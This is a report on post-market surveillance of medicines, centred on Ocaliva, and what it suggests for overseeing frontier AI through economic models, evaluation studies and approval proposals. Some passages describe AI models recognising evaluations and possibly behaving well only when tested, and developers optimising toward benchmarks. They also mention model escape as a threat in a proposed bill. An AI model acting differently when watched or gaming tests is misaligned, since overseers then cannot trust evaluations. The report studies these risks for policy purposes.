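# Post-market surveillance in regulated sectors and its lessons for frontier AI oversight

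## Post-market surveillance and what makes general-purpose models hard to watch

Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and use of safety evidence about a product after its release. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars all practise it because pre-sale tests involve few people over a short time, under conditions the tester chose. Injuries that are rare, slow to develop, or affect people the tests left out appear later. The usual tools are incident reports (records of a harm or failure that doctors, patients, pilots or companies send to a regulator or shared database), investigations of single accidents, studies of large populations, and legal powers to rewrite a product's instructions, recall it or suspend its sale. Since 2023, several researchers and institutes have proposed similar arrangements for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability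 available at the time).

Post-market surveillance of medicines grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The West German firm Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged embryos, and by the usual estimate around 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs or other injuries. No public body was responsible for collecting doctors' suspicions, and four years passed before two physicians, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately connected the birth defects with the drug. In 1964 Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme, which invited doctors to report suspected side effects to a national committee, and in 1968 the World Health Organization began to pool reports from several countries. The United States had largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug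 Administration (FDA), refused to clear the application. Congress still responded to the disaster in 1962 by requiring stricter tests before sale.

### One drug from approval to withdrawal

Ocaliva, the brand name of obeticholic acid, went through every stage of the process. It treats primary biliary cholangitis, a rare chronic disease that destroys the bile ducts in the liver, causing bile to build up and damage the organ. The FDA approved it in May 2016 for patients whom the standard drug did not help enough. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on an early sign of benefit, in this case a fall in alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme measured in liver tests. Nobody had yet shown that the drug helped patients live longer or avoid a liver transplant, so the FDA required the maker, Intercept Pharmaceuticals, to test this in a further trial after release.

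The FDA (2017) issued the first warning 16 months later. In the 13 months after approval, the agency had received reports of 19 deaths and 11 serious liver injuries, with three patients in both counts. The totals alone were weak evidence, because the FDA receives reports only if somebody sends them, and patients with this disease can die of it without taking any drug. The doses turned the reports into a signal, a pattern in safety data that suggests a product may be causing harm and calls for a closer look. Of the eight patients whose death reports gave a cause, seven had moderately or severely impaired livers and had taken 5 mg every day, although the label told doctors to start such patients on 5 mg once a week. In February 2018 the FDA (2018) added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the label.

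Wrong dosing explained only some of the harm. Four of the patients in the 2017 reports had suffered serious liver injury on the correct daily dose, with little or no prior loss of liver function. In May 2021, the FDA's *Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) by Intercept Pharmaceuticals* (2021) reported 25 cases of serious liver injury over five years, all in patients taking the recommended dose. The agency then ruled the drug out for patients with advanced cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, but some of them went on taking it.

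The results of the required trial came last. The FDA's *Serious liver injury being observed in patients without cirrhosis taking Ocaliva* (2024) covers the patients whom the label still allowed to take the drug. Of 81 patients on Ocaliva, 7 needed a liver transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo, and the placebo patient had switched to commercially sold Ocaliva two years before the operation. Four other patients on Ocaliva died, compared with one on placebo. The hazard ratio for transplant or death was 4.77, meaning that at any given time patients on the drug had nearly five times the risk, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 22.09. With so few events, the data showed that there was probably a difference but very little about its size.

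In August 2025, the FDA told Intercept that the trial had not verified a benefit and that patients with early disease had suffered an excess of transplants and deaths (*Intercept Pharmaceuticals, Inc., et al.; Withdrawal of Approval of New Drug Application*, 2025). It recommended that the company request withdrawal. Intercept disagreed with the assessment but complied. The drug left the American market on 14 November 2025 (Intercept Pharmaceuticals, 2025), nearly nine and a half years after approval.

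The incident reports exposed a prescribing error fairly quickly because they included the dose, which could be compared with the dose on the label. They were much weaker evidence on whether the drug injured people who took it as directed, since the disease itself ends in liver failure. They also did not include the number of people exposed, which is needed to turn a count of harms into a rate. The trial supplied both that number and a comparison group. The FDA had required the trial as a condition of approval, and under the terms of that approval a failure to verify the benefit counted against the drug, so the agency did not have to prove harm beyond dispute. Much of the force of the evidence gathered after release therefore came from terms set before it.

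### What a frontier model changes

Ocaliva was a relatively easy product to monitor. Every tablet contained the same compound, the label specified its use, and a named company was responsible for it. A liver transplant is an injury that is hard to overlook, and patients got the drug through doctors and pharmacists, whom the FDA could write to. Surveillance in other sectors relies on much the same conditions. They are all weaker for frontier models, some far more so than others.

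A drug tablet made in 2017 is the same product as one made in 2024, so investigators can combine reports from both years. An AI developer can retrain or replace a model within months, and a report about an earlier version may have little bearing on the one in use now. Even an unchanged version behaves differently depending on the system around it. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models while they run, Ansari (2026) points out that a modest model becomes a powerful agent once engineers give it tools and memory and let it work in a loop, and that extra computing time per answer also adds capability. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the same input can produce different outputs. An investigator who repeats the prompt from an incident report may therefore not reproduce the failure.

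Drug surveillance also relies on a label that defines correct use. A daily dose of Ocaliva counted as an error only because the FDA label specified a weekly one. Doctors do prescribe drugs off-label, and Weidinger and colleagues grant that people put personal computers to unplanned uses too, but they argue that generative AI differs because its makers often design it to be open-ended. The same model drafts emails, screens job applicants and answers medical questions, and an error rate that would be a minor problem in one of these uses would be unacceptable in another. Developers' terms of use list what is forbidden but don't define correct use for everything else, so it is hard to say whether a model was "used as directed". The AI Now Institute, which studied the FDA for lessons about AI, also names defining the boundary of the regulated market as a practical challenge.

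Responsibility is easier to trace for a drug than for a general-purpose model. Every legal tablet of obeticholic acid could be traced to a company with its own FDA approval, either Intercept or, from 2023, one of three generic manufacturers, and the FDA withdrew all four approvals together. The chain for models is longer. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) places two roles between developer and user: a host, which runs the model on its servers, and an application provider, or deployer, which builds the model into its own product. For instance, Microsoft hosts a model developed by the French company Mistral, and the language-learning service Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When different companies fill them, each holds part of the evidence, and customers expect their suppliers to keep it confidential.

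A patient knows which pills she took, but a person harmed by an AI system may never have used it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of recruiters whose AI systems mark applicants down because of their names. Each applicant sees an ordinary rejection, with no sign that a model was used, let alone which one. Some harms are more visible, such as when a user follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, but the doctor who treats her has no routine reason to ask about a chatbot.

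The last condition, a way to reach users, depends on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, the developer keeps the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. Every request passes through a point where somebody can record it, and the developer can alter the model or switch it off for everyone at once, which is faster than any drug recall has been. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it.

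The contrast is a little less sharp in practice, because many organisations run open-weight models on rented cloud servers. Stein and colleagues observe that the host still receives usage data in those cases. The data become hard to collect when companies and individuals run the model on their own machines. Of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, Ansari rates the technical basis for fifteen as already in commercial production. He assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of no more than medium capability, and he relies on evidence from large commercial providers. Further training by a third party can also remove a model's internal safeguards, though controls on the platform around it may survive. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

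### How the idea reached AI

Proposals to treat AI in this way borrowed openly from drug and device regulation. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts to compare general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Its best-known recommendation was an approval gate before release, but several others concern what happens afterwards. The institute wanted developers and deployers to disclose incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). It also suggested an ombudsman for complaints and wanted the law to compel developers, deployers and hosting sites to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. One reason for the emphasis on monitoring is that the FDA judges devices in narrow contexts, which the institute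 acknowledged as a limit of its analogy. A similar approval gate could miss the unexpected abilities of a general-purpose model, and heavier obligations after release might have to compensate.

*Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a 2023 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, notes that US agencies each oversee AI in one sector, while a single widely used model can cause harm in many sectors at once. The paper argues for oversight that can monitor, investigate and respond across all of a model's uses and hold its developer accountable for downstream harms. It proposes this oversight, which may require a new agency, as a complement to sector regulators and pre-release licensing, not a replacement for them.

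Stein and Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale*, turned to the period after sale in June 2024 and asked who holds which information. Building on this, their paper with Jamie Bernardi later that year divided monitoring into three layers. Integration and usage information covers which companies build on a model, in which sectors, and how heavily they use it; hosts hold most of this. Application usage information covers what people do with the resulting products, such as how often a chatbot answers medical questions, and comes mainly from deployers. Impact and incident information covers adverse events, near misses and slower social effects such as job losses. Much of it has to come from outside the companies, through incident reports and surveys of affected people.

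Stein and colleagues mainly argue that governments should link the layers to one another and then link what they learn to a specific remedy, hence the word "interconnected" in the paper's title. The FDA did a small version of this with Ocaliva. In 2017 it compared reports of deaths with the doses the patients had taken and warned doctors about the dosing, and in February 2018 it added the boxed warning to the label. For AI, usage volumes could turn incident counts into rates, and application data could show what the model was doing when things went wrong. Stein and colleagues also caution that chat logs are private, that users who consent to share theirs are a biased sample, and that a company required to publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse.

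Their evidence that monitoring works comes from other industries and is mixed. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows, and accident investigation by transport safety boards cut deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries. For AI, they offered proposals but no results from any government. The Ocaliva trial took until 2024 to give a usable answer about one compound with one purpose, even though the regulator had made finding that answer a condition of approval. When a frontier model goes on sale with no such condition, the evidence gathered afterwards has to take the place of a judgement made before sale, for a product with no fixed use and often no fixed version. It is unclear whether that evidence can do the job that approval does in other sectors.

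## Economic models of testing first against correcting later

Economists usually compare testing first with correcting later by weighing the drawbacks of each. Testing before release delays a product's benefits, while releasing it without the test exposes people to any faults until they are noticed. A small invented example shows which numbers determine the better choice.

### A break-even example

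Suppose a new AI model is worth 100 a week to its users, in any currency. It has a 5% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cost people 1,000 a week until somebody notices it and the developer corrects it. An eight-week test before release would catch 60% of such faults.

Testing first means losing eight weeks of benefit, or 800. The test helps only if the model has a fault (a 5% chance) and the test catches it (60%), so the chance that it helps is 3%. When it does, it prevents 1,000 in harm for each week the fault would have lasted. Testing therefore prevents an average of 30 in harm per week of detection lag, the time from the first harm to the moment someone able to act recognises it. The break-even lag is 800 / 30, or about 27 weeks. Testing first is better than releasing at once and correcting later only if monitoring would take longer than that to find a fault.

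Some losses outlast the correction. Let D be a one-off loss that strikes when a faulty model reaches users and that nobody can make good afterwards. Even if the lag is only eight weeks, the test now saves 3% of (8,000 + D), which passes 800 once D exceeds about 18,700. That is roughly what the fault would cost in 19 ordinary weeks, so quick correction loses its advantage at a fairly modest irreversible loss. In general, testing first pays when

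T × b < p × h × (c × L + D)

where T is the length of the test in weeks, b the weekly benefit, p the probability of a fault, h the share of faults the test catches, c the weekly harm and L the detection lag.

If D, the loss from releasing a faulty model, is very large, the choice becomes whether to release the model at all. The test misses 40% of faults, which leaves a 2% chance that a faulty model reaches users. If D is one million, the expected loss is 20,000, or 200 weeks of benefit. The test can't remove this loss, and monitoring comes too late to prevent it.

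The example counts the eight weeks of benefit as lost, although a test may only postpone them. It assumes that the test takes time but is otherwise free, and that it never rejects a sound model. It also assumes that monitoring always finds the fault eventually, and that the developer then corrects it instantly and for free. In the example, harm starts at full strength in the first week, whereas real use builds up gradually. The decision-maker is assumed to know all the figures in advance and to give the public's losses the same weight as the benefits. A developer that bears only a tenth of the harm would save 3 a week by testing, rather than 30, so its break-even lag would be 267 weeks, more than five years.

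### Harm that cannot be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of irreversible loss. It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of eventually turning out to be harmful, an event the paper calls a disaster. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, since a more capable tool does more harm in the wrong hands. When a disaster occurs, each sector already using the new technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and the rest switch back at once. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

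A planner who wants the best outcome for society switches a sector to the new technology only when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming. The term in square brackets is the long-run loss from being stuck, where δ is the damage, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies. Irreversibility is the only reason to wait in this model. If η were zero, the right side would be zero, and the planner would adopt as soon as there was any gain, however likely the disaster.

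In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each month without a disaster lowers the estimated risk, so the planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others later, usually at an accelerating pace. When the damage would outweigh the benefits, a technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, be adopted more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and its distant benefits become so large that a short delay loses little by comparison. Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes set sector by sector or, where regulators can't manage that, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They warn that these conclusions depend on their assumptions.

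Much depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which means waiting alone produces information. The economist Gans (2024) assumes the opposite in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of seeing a warning of harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI in the first period, so society learns nothing if no one uses it.

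With a benefit b of 1 per period, damage d of 10 if AI proves harmful, and a discount factor δ of 0.9 (Gans's weight on the second period), full adoption in the first period has an expected value of b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b if society can reverse it. This value stays positive until the probability of harm μ reaches about 17%. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the threshold where this expression gives a plus.) Without learning, the planner would stop adopting at 10%. Between 10% and 17%, society accepts an expected loss now to find out whether the technology is safe. If adoption is irreversible, the planner adopts fully only up to about 5.5%. Above that, the planner starts with partial use, much like a restricted release, and avoids AI altogether once harm is likely enough.

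A developer can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but slow effects such as job losses appear only with use. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay therefore applies best to harms that tests can find, and Gans's case for early use applies best to reversible harms that tests miss.

Some products fall between the extremes because a regulator can withdraw them, but only at a cost. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator who learns an activity's true effect only after it has begun and can then undo it at a cost k. Blocking the activity beforehand is right only if its expected effect on welfare is negative and k is above a certain threshold. Greater uncertainty raises that threshold, because the regulator can stop the bad outcomes and keep the good ones. The regulator in their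 model cannot test the activity first, so a positive expected effect is enough reason to allow it. The AI model in the example also has a positive expected effect, 50 a week even if nobody ever finds the fault, but testing it first can still be worthwhile.

Firms can also raise k on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a later break-up more expensive by starting to integrate its platform with WhatsApp. Similarly, an AI model becomes more expensive to withdraw when customers build their systems around it, whether or not the developer intends this. Once the developer releases the model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model.

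### Who pays for harm and who looks for it

Developers who don't pay for most of the harm their faults cause will test too little, and the law can respond with liability or with safety rules. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell modelled the choice between them. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to take care, and it usually knows its own risks better than an official does. Liability weakens when victims don't sue or when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. A safety rule doesn't depend on lawsuits, but a regulator with limited information sets one standard for firms whose risks differ. Neither is always better. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) summarize the finding in *Regulation with Experimentation*, writing that combining the two improves welfare whenever injurers can escape suit or courts are unpredictable. Frontier AI developers seem able to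 escape some suits, since a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that a model screened her is unlikely to sue its developer. That supports having some rules before release, though it doesn't settle how strict they should be.

Henry and colleagues add time to the problem. In their model, a product is either good or bad, and noisy evidence about it accumulates. Gathering evidence costs money before release. After release it costs nothing directly, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The best policy has three cut-offs for the estimated probability that the product is good. Before release, the planner abandons the product if the estimate falls below the lowest cut-off and releases it if the estimate rises above the highest. After release, the planner withdraws it if the estimate falls to the middle one. In these terms, accelerated approval gave Ocaliva a low cut-off for release, and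 the required trial continued to produce evidence.

In the model, a firm earns the same income from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release immediately and never withdraw. The best regulation depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If it doesn't benefit them, making the firm liable for all harm is enough, because the firm's gains and losses then match society's. If these outside benefits are small, the best policy combines approval, compulsory withdrawal and some liability, which discourages firms from testing poor products for too long in the hope of approval. If they are large, full liability makes the firm give up on testing too early and withdraw too soon, since it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. For such products, Henry and colleagues recommend no liability and lenient standards for both approval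 and withdrawal.

They find this pattern in existing law, which relies mainly on liability for ordinary goods and on clinical trials for drugs, with aircraft in between under fairly lenient certification. The fit is weak evidence that the law is right. Boeing's 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days and later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, a record equally consistent with leniency being a mistake. Their advice also assumes that evidence is public and that withdrawing a product ends the harm. Neither is reliably true of frontier models, so the argument for lenient approval is weaker for them.

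Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model who should investigate the possible harms of new technologies, including AI. In their model, the regulator can investigate only once a product is on the market, while the firm can start earlier but only by taking resources away from development. It is efficient for whichever party can investigate at lower cost to take the main responsibility. But if the law sets fines, bans and investigation budgets so that the regulator acts efficiently after release, the firm has no reason to look for harm beforehand. When expected harm is modest, finding it only brings fines, and when expected harm is large, proof can spare the firm a ban but the fines then take all its profit. To get firms to investigate, the law must accept some inefficiency later, for instance by letting the regulator ban a product without proof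 even when the expected harm is small.

Strong regulatory powers after release could therefore weaken testing before release. This is less worrying for hosted AI models than for the products Figueroa and colleagues mainly discuss, such as asbestos and lead paint, which are hard to modify. An AI developer that finds a fault early can often fix it, so it has some incentive to look for one.

### Simulations of AI supervision and evaluation

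In all these models, the regulator notices whatever evidence arrives. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated a supervisor with too many reports to read. Each month it receives an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from crowdsourced testing and 5 from experts. Every report has a processing cost, a potential damage and a score for how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. The supervisor can handle half the usual workload. The researchers compared four policies in 100 runs each. Each run covered 15 simulated months, with the first three used only to set the supervisor's capacity.

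The reports a supervisor handled had a mean potential damage of 181 when taken in order of arrival, 205 when picked at random, and 559 when taken highest priority first. A policy that also sought variety across types of risk reached 458. The researchers then let reporters respond to how often the supervisor acted on their reports. Experts became more willing to report, users and crowdsourced testers became less willing, and neglected problems such as poor content moderation returned.

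Much of this follows from the inputs, since a policy that selects reports for high scores will process reports with high scores. The researchers also gave expert reports a damage scale of 500, against 100 for users' reports, which largely explains the tilt towards experts. They repeated the comparison of arrival order and priority on more than 150,000 real ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic, but they used no supervisor's records and took potential damage from an automatic toxicity score. The exercise therefore shows how the sorting behaves but gives little evidence about actual harm. In the break-even example, the lag L varies when staff are limited, depending on who reports a fault and how serious it looks. Mild problems that affect many people are likely to wait longest.

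The example also assumed a fixed catch rate for the test, but developers adapt to the tests they face. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market over 40 monthly rounds with six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Large language models played the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules determined their behavior in others. The simulated developers invested in whatever the benchmarks seemed to reward. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction it gave the customers whose needs best matched the benchmark.

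Keeping benchmarks private is a common defence against developers who train for the test. Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and how well models served customers on 10 of 13 benchmarks in the runs with language models and on 9 in the rule-based runs. It widened the gap on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private versions weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. In the clinical benchmark, some credit moved from medical knowledge to general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although the models served customers no better.

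Dave and colleagues set those weights by hand and offer the results as hypotheses for others to test. The widening on the clinical and legal benchmarks disappeared in rule-based runs that began with a different set of benchmarks. Dave and colleagues also doubt that the mechanism applies to FDA-style approval, and the developers in their simulation run no internal safety tests. The simulation gives a reason to measure a test's catch rate repeatedly, but does not estimate how fast that rate declines.

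### What data must supply

Deciding whether a particular AI model needs to be tested first requires measurements that the economic models and simulations can't provide, most obviously of the detection lag. The FDA first warned about Ocaliva some 70 weeks after approval, far longer than the 27 weeks in the example, although the weekly costs and benefits were different.

An average lag calculated only from known faults is too short because it omits the faults that nobody found. Suppose monitoring catches half of all faults after eight weeks and the rest last for the model's entire one-year life. The average lag is then 30 weeks, which makes testing first worthwhile, even though every recorded fault was found in eight weeks. The share of harm that monitoring detects matters as much as its speed and is harder to measure.

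A larger share of reversible harm has the opposite effect. If refunds or corrected decisions later make up for half of the weekly loss, the test saves only 15 a week and the break-even lag doubles to 53 weeks. Irreversible harm, such as the publication of a private medical record, belongs in D.

The example may overstate the loss from delay more than any other figure. It assumes that users have nothing while they wait, but the previous model usually remains available while a developer tests its successor. If the old model provides 80 of the 100, the loss from eight weeks of testing falls from 800 to 160, and the break-even lag falls from 27 weeks to just over five.

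## Testing before release and the case for approval

In the break-even example, a hypothetical test before release catches 60% of faults. The share a real test catches depends on how many cases the testers see, how long they watch, and how closely the test resembles later use. Drug trials show most clearly how these factors limit testing, because regulators have decades of records on what the trials missed.

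### What a drug trial can rule out

A clinical trial assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so a difference between the groups comes from either the drug or chance. This gives strong evidence about common effects that appear within months, but the number of patients limits which rare harms a trial can detect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who claimed a death rate of zero that n operations without a death still allow a true rate of up to about 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate of a harm is p, the chance that none of n patients experiences it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n once n is above 30.

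Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news site. If no one in a trial of 1,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases if a million people take the drug. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients. If the disease being treated causes the same injury, as with Ocaliva, researchers also need a comparison group and usually even more patients.

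*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after approval. For 71 of them (32%), the FDA later added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication, or the drug was withdrawn for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Only three drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that the FDA had approved few drugs that were too dangerous to sell. The study counted only risks that somebody noticed, so 32% is a minimum.

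Drugs with accelerated approval, like Ocaliva, had a 2.2 times higher rate of later safety events than other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* gives a higher figure for cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020: 36 of 52 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs would qualify under their narrower definition.

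### What AI tests measure

AI developers and outside testers mostly use two methods before release. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and scoring the results. Red-teaming tests how well a model's safeguards hold by having people attack it with hostile prompts or unusual situations to see whether they can make it misbehave. Neither method measures how many people will come to harm, which also depends on who uses the model and what other barriers they face.

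Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Both are biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. The stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers have a more manageable list of risks to check. They know, for example, that many drugs damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what it leads to. No comparable list exists for a model that people can use for almost anything.

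Suppose testers send a model 10,000 prompts and get no dangerous answer. If those prompts were a random sample of future use, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles ten million requests. But the prompts are not a random sample, because nobody knows beforehand what people will ask a general-purpose model. Patients in a drug trial at least have the disease that the drug treats. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can also keep rephrasing the question until the model gives one. The limit therefore doesn't apply to real use, and the test gives no numerical estimate of the risk.

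Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell raised the concern that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests but not in real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary ones well above chance, though less reliably than human raters. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but the possibility makes a good result weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, especially on a test for deception.

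### A randomised trial with novices

Researchers can also run something close to a drug trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that making a virus requires. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, with no training except in safety and basic AI use. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

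The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues also analysed each task in two ways. The first analysis included everyone and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. In that analysis, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a gap that chance could explain (P = 0.059). The second analysis included only the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, and the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). No other task showed a significant difference in either analysis. The second cell-growing result is less reliable than it looks, because access to AI may have influenced who stayed.

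With only nine successes on the main measure, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

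The same generation of models had beaten experts on written biology tests, and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. A regulator that relied on the written tests would probably have overestimated the danger novices posed to the public. Hong and colleagues also warn against underestimating the danger, because their result does not estimate the worst case and newer tools make fewer errors. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and developers had released newer models by 18 February 2026, the date of the paper.

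### Proposals for an approval gate

Premarket gating bars a product from release until it has passed a required test or approval. American drug law began without it. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block their release. In 1937 a company sold a liquid version of a common antibacterial drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale. A simple toxicity test would have stopped the product, but few dangers of an AI model are as easy to test for.

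Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next stage, such as selling the product. They do not recommend it for AI yet, because the product and the responsible company are hard to pin down and a regulator may not know which injuries to look for or when a test is under way. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules could change this.

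*Certified Safe* offers the most detailed plan for an approval system, based largely on the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft types. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the regulator would check the results and issue a deployment card, which the model would need for release and which would state the conditions of legal use.

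Company leaders have since moved towards outside testing as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted such testing before public release. They disagree about who should be able to stop a model's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June that the government regulate frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft, and block or reverse the release of those that fail. OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

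Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the securities industry funds and the US government oversees. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before release in the American market. The body would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own tests without showing them to developers.

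The proposals also differ in what happens when the authorities do nothing. Under *Certified Safe*, the model stays unreleased. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more. The developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An executive order from June 2026 sets up only voluntary access and rules out compulsory licensing.

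Anthropic's own draft bill puts a heavier burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a rule under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent and large enough to cause losses above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this is closer to an emergency power than to approval, since a release goes ahead unless the government acts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei set out broader principles at the end of November, including risk assessments before training and government authority to block unsafe models.

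### Objections to approval

The most basic difficulty is measuring how dangerous a model is. After the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. To deal with this, Hassabis would keep the review voluntary until the tests have been shown to work. American drug regulation developed in a similar order. Regulators gained the power to remove drugs in 1906, began reviewing their safety in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. The drawback, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harms may occur before regulators have learned enough. The difficulty of measurement is therefore an argument against a strict pass mark now, but a much weaker one against compulsory testing.

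Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular worry with an industry-funded body. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups asked the Senate in September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Hassabis proposes putting independent experts on the board and using tests that the companies have not seen. Neither measure protects the body from politicians. TechCentral cites critics who fear that it could become a tool of the White House, and notes that a determined administration could still bypass it with measures like the export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model in June. Anthropic's requirement of a judge's order guards against political misuse but also makes a justified block harder to obtain.

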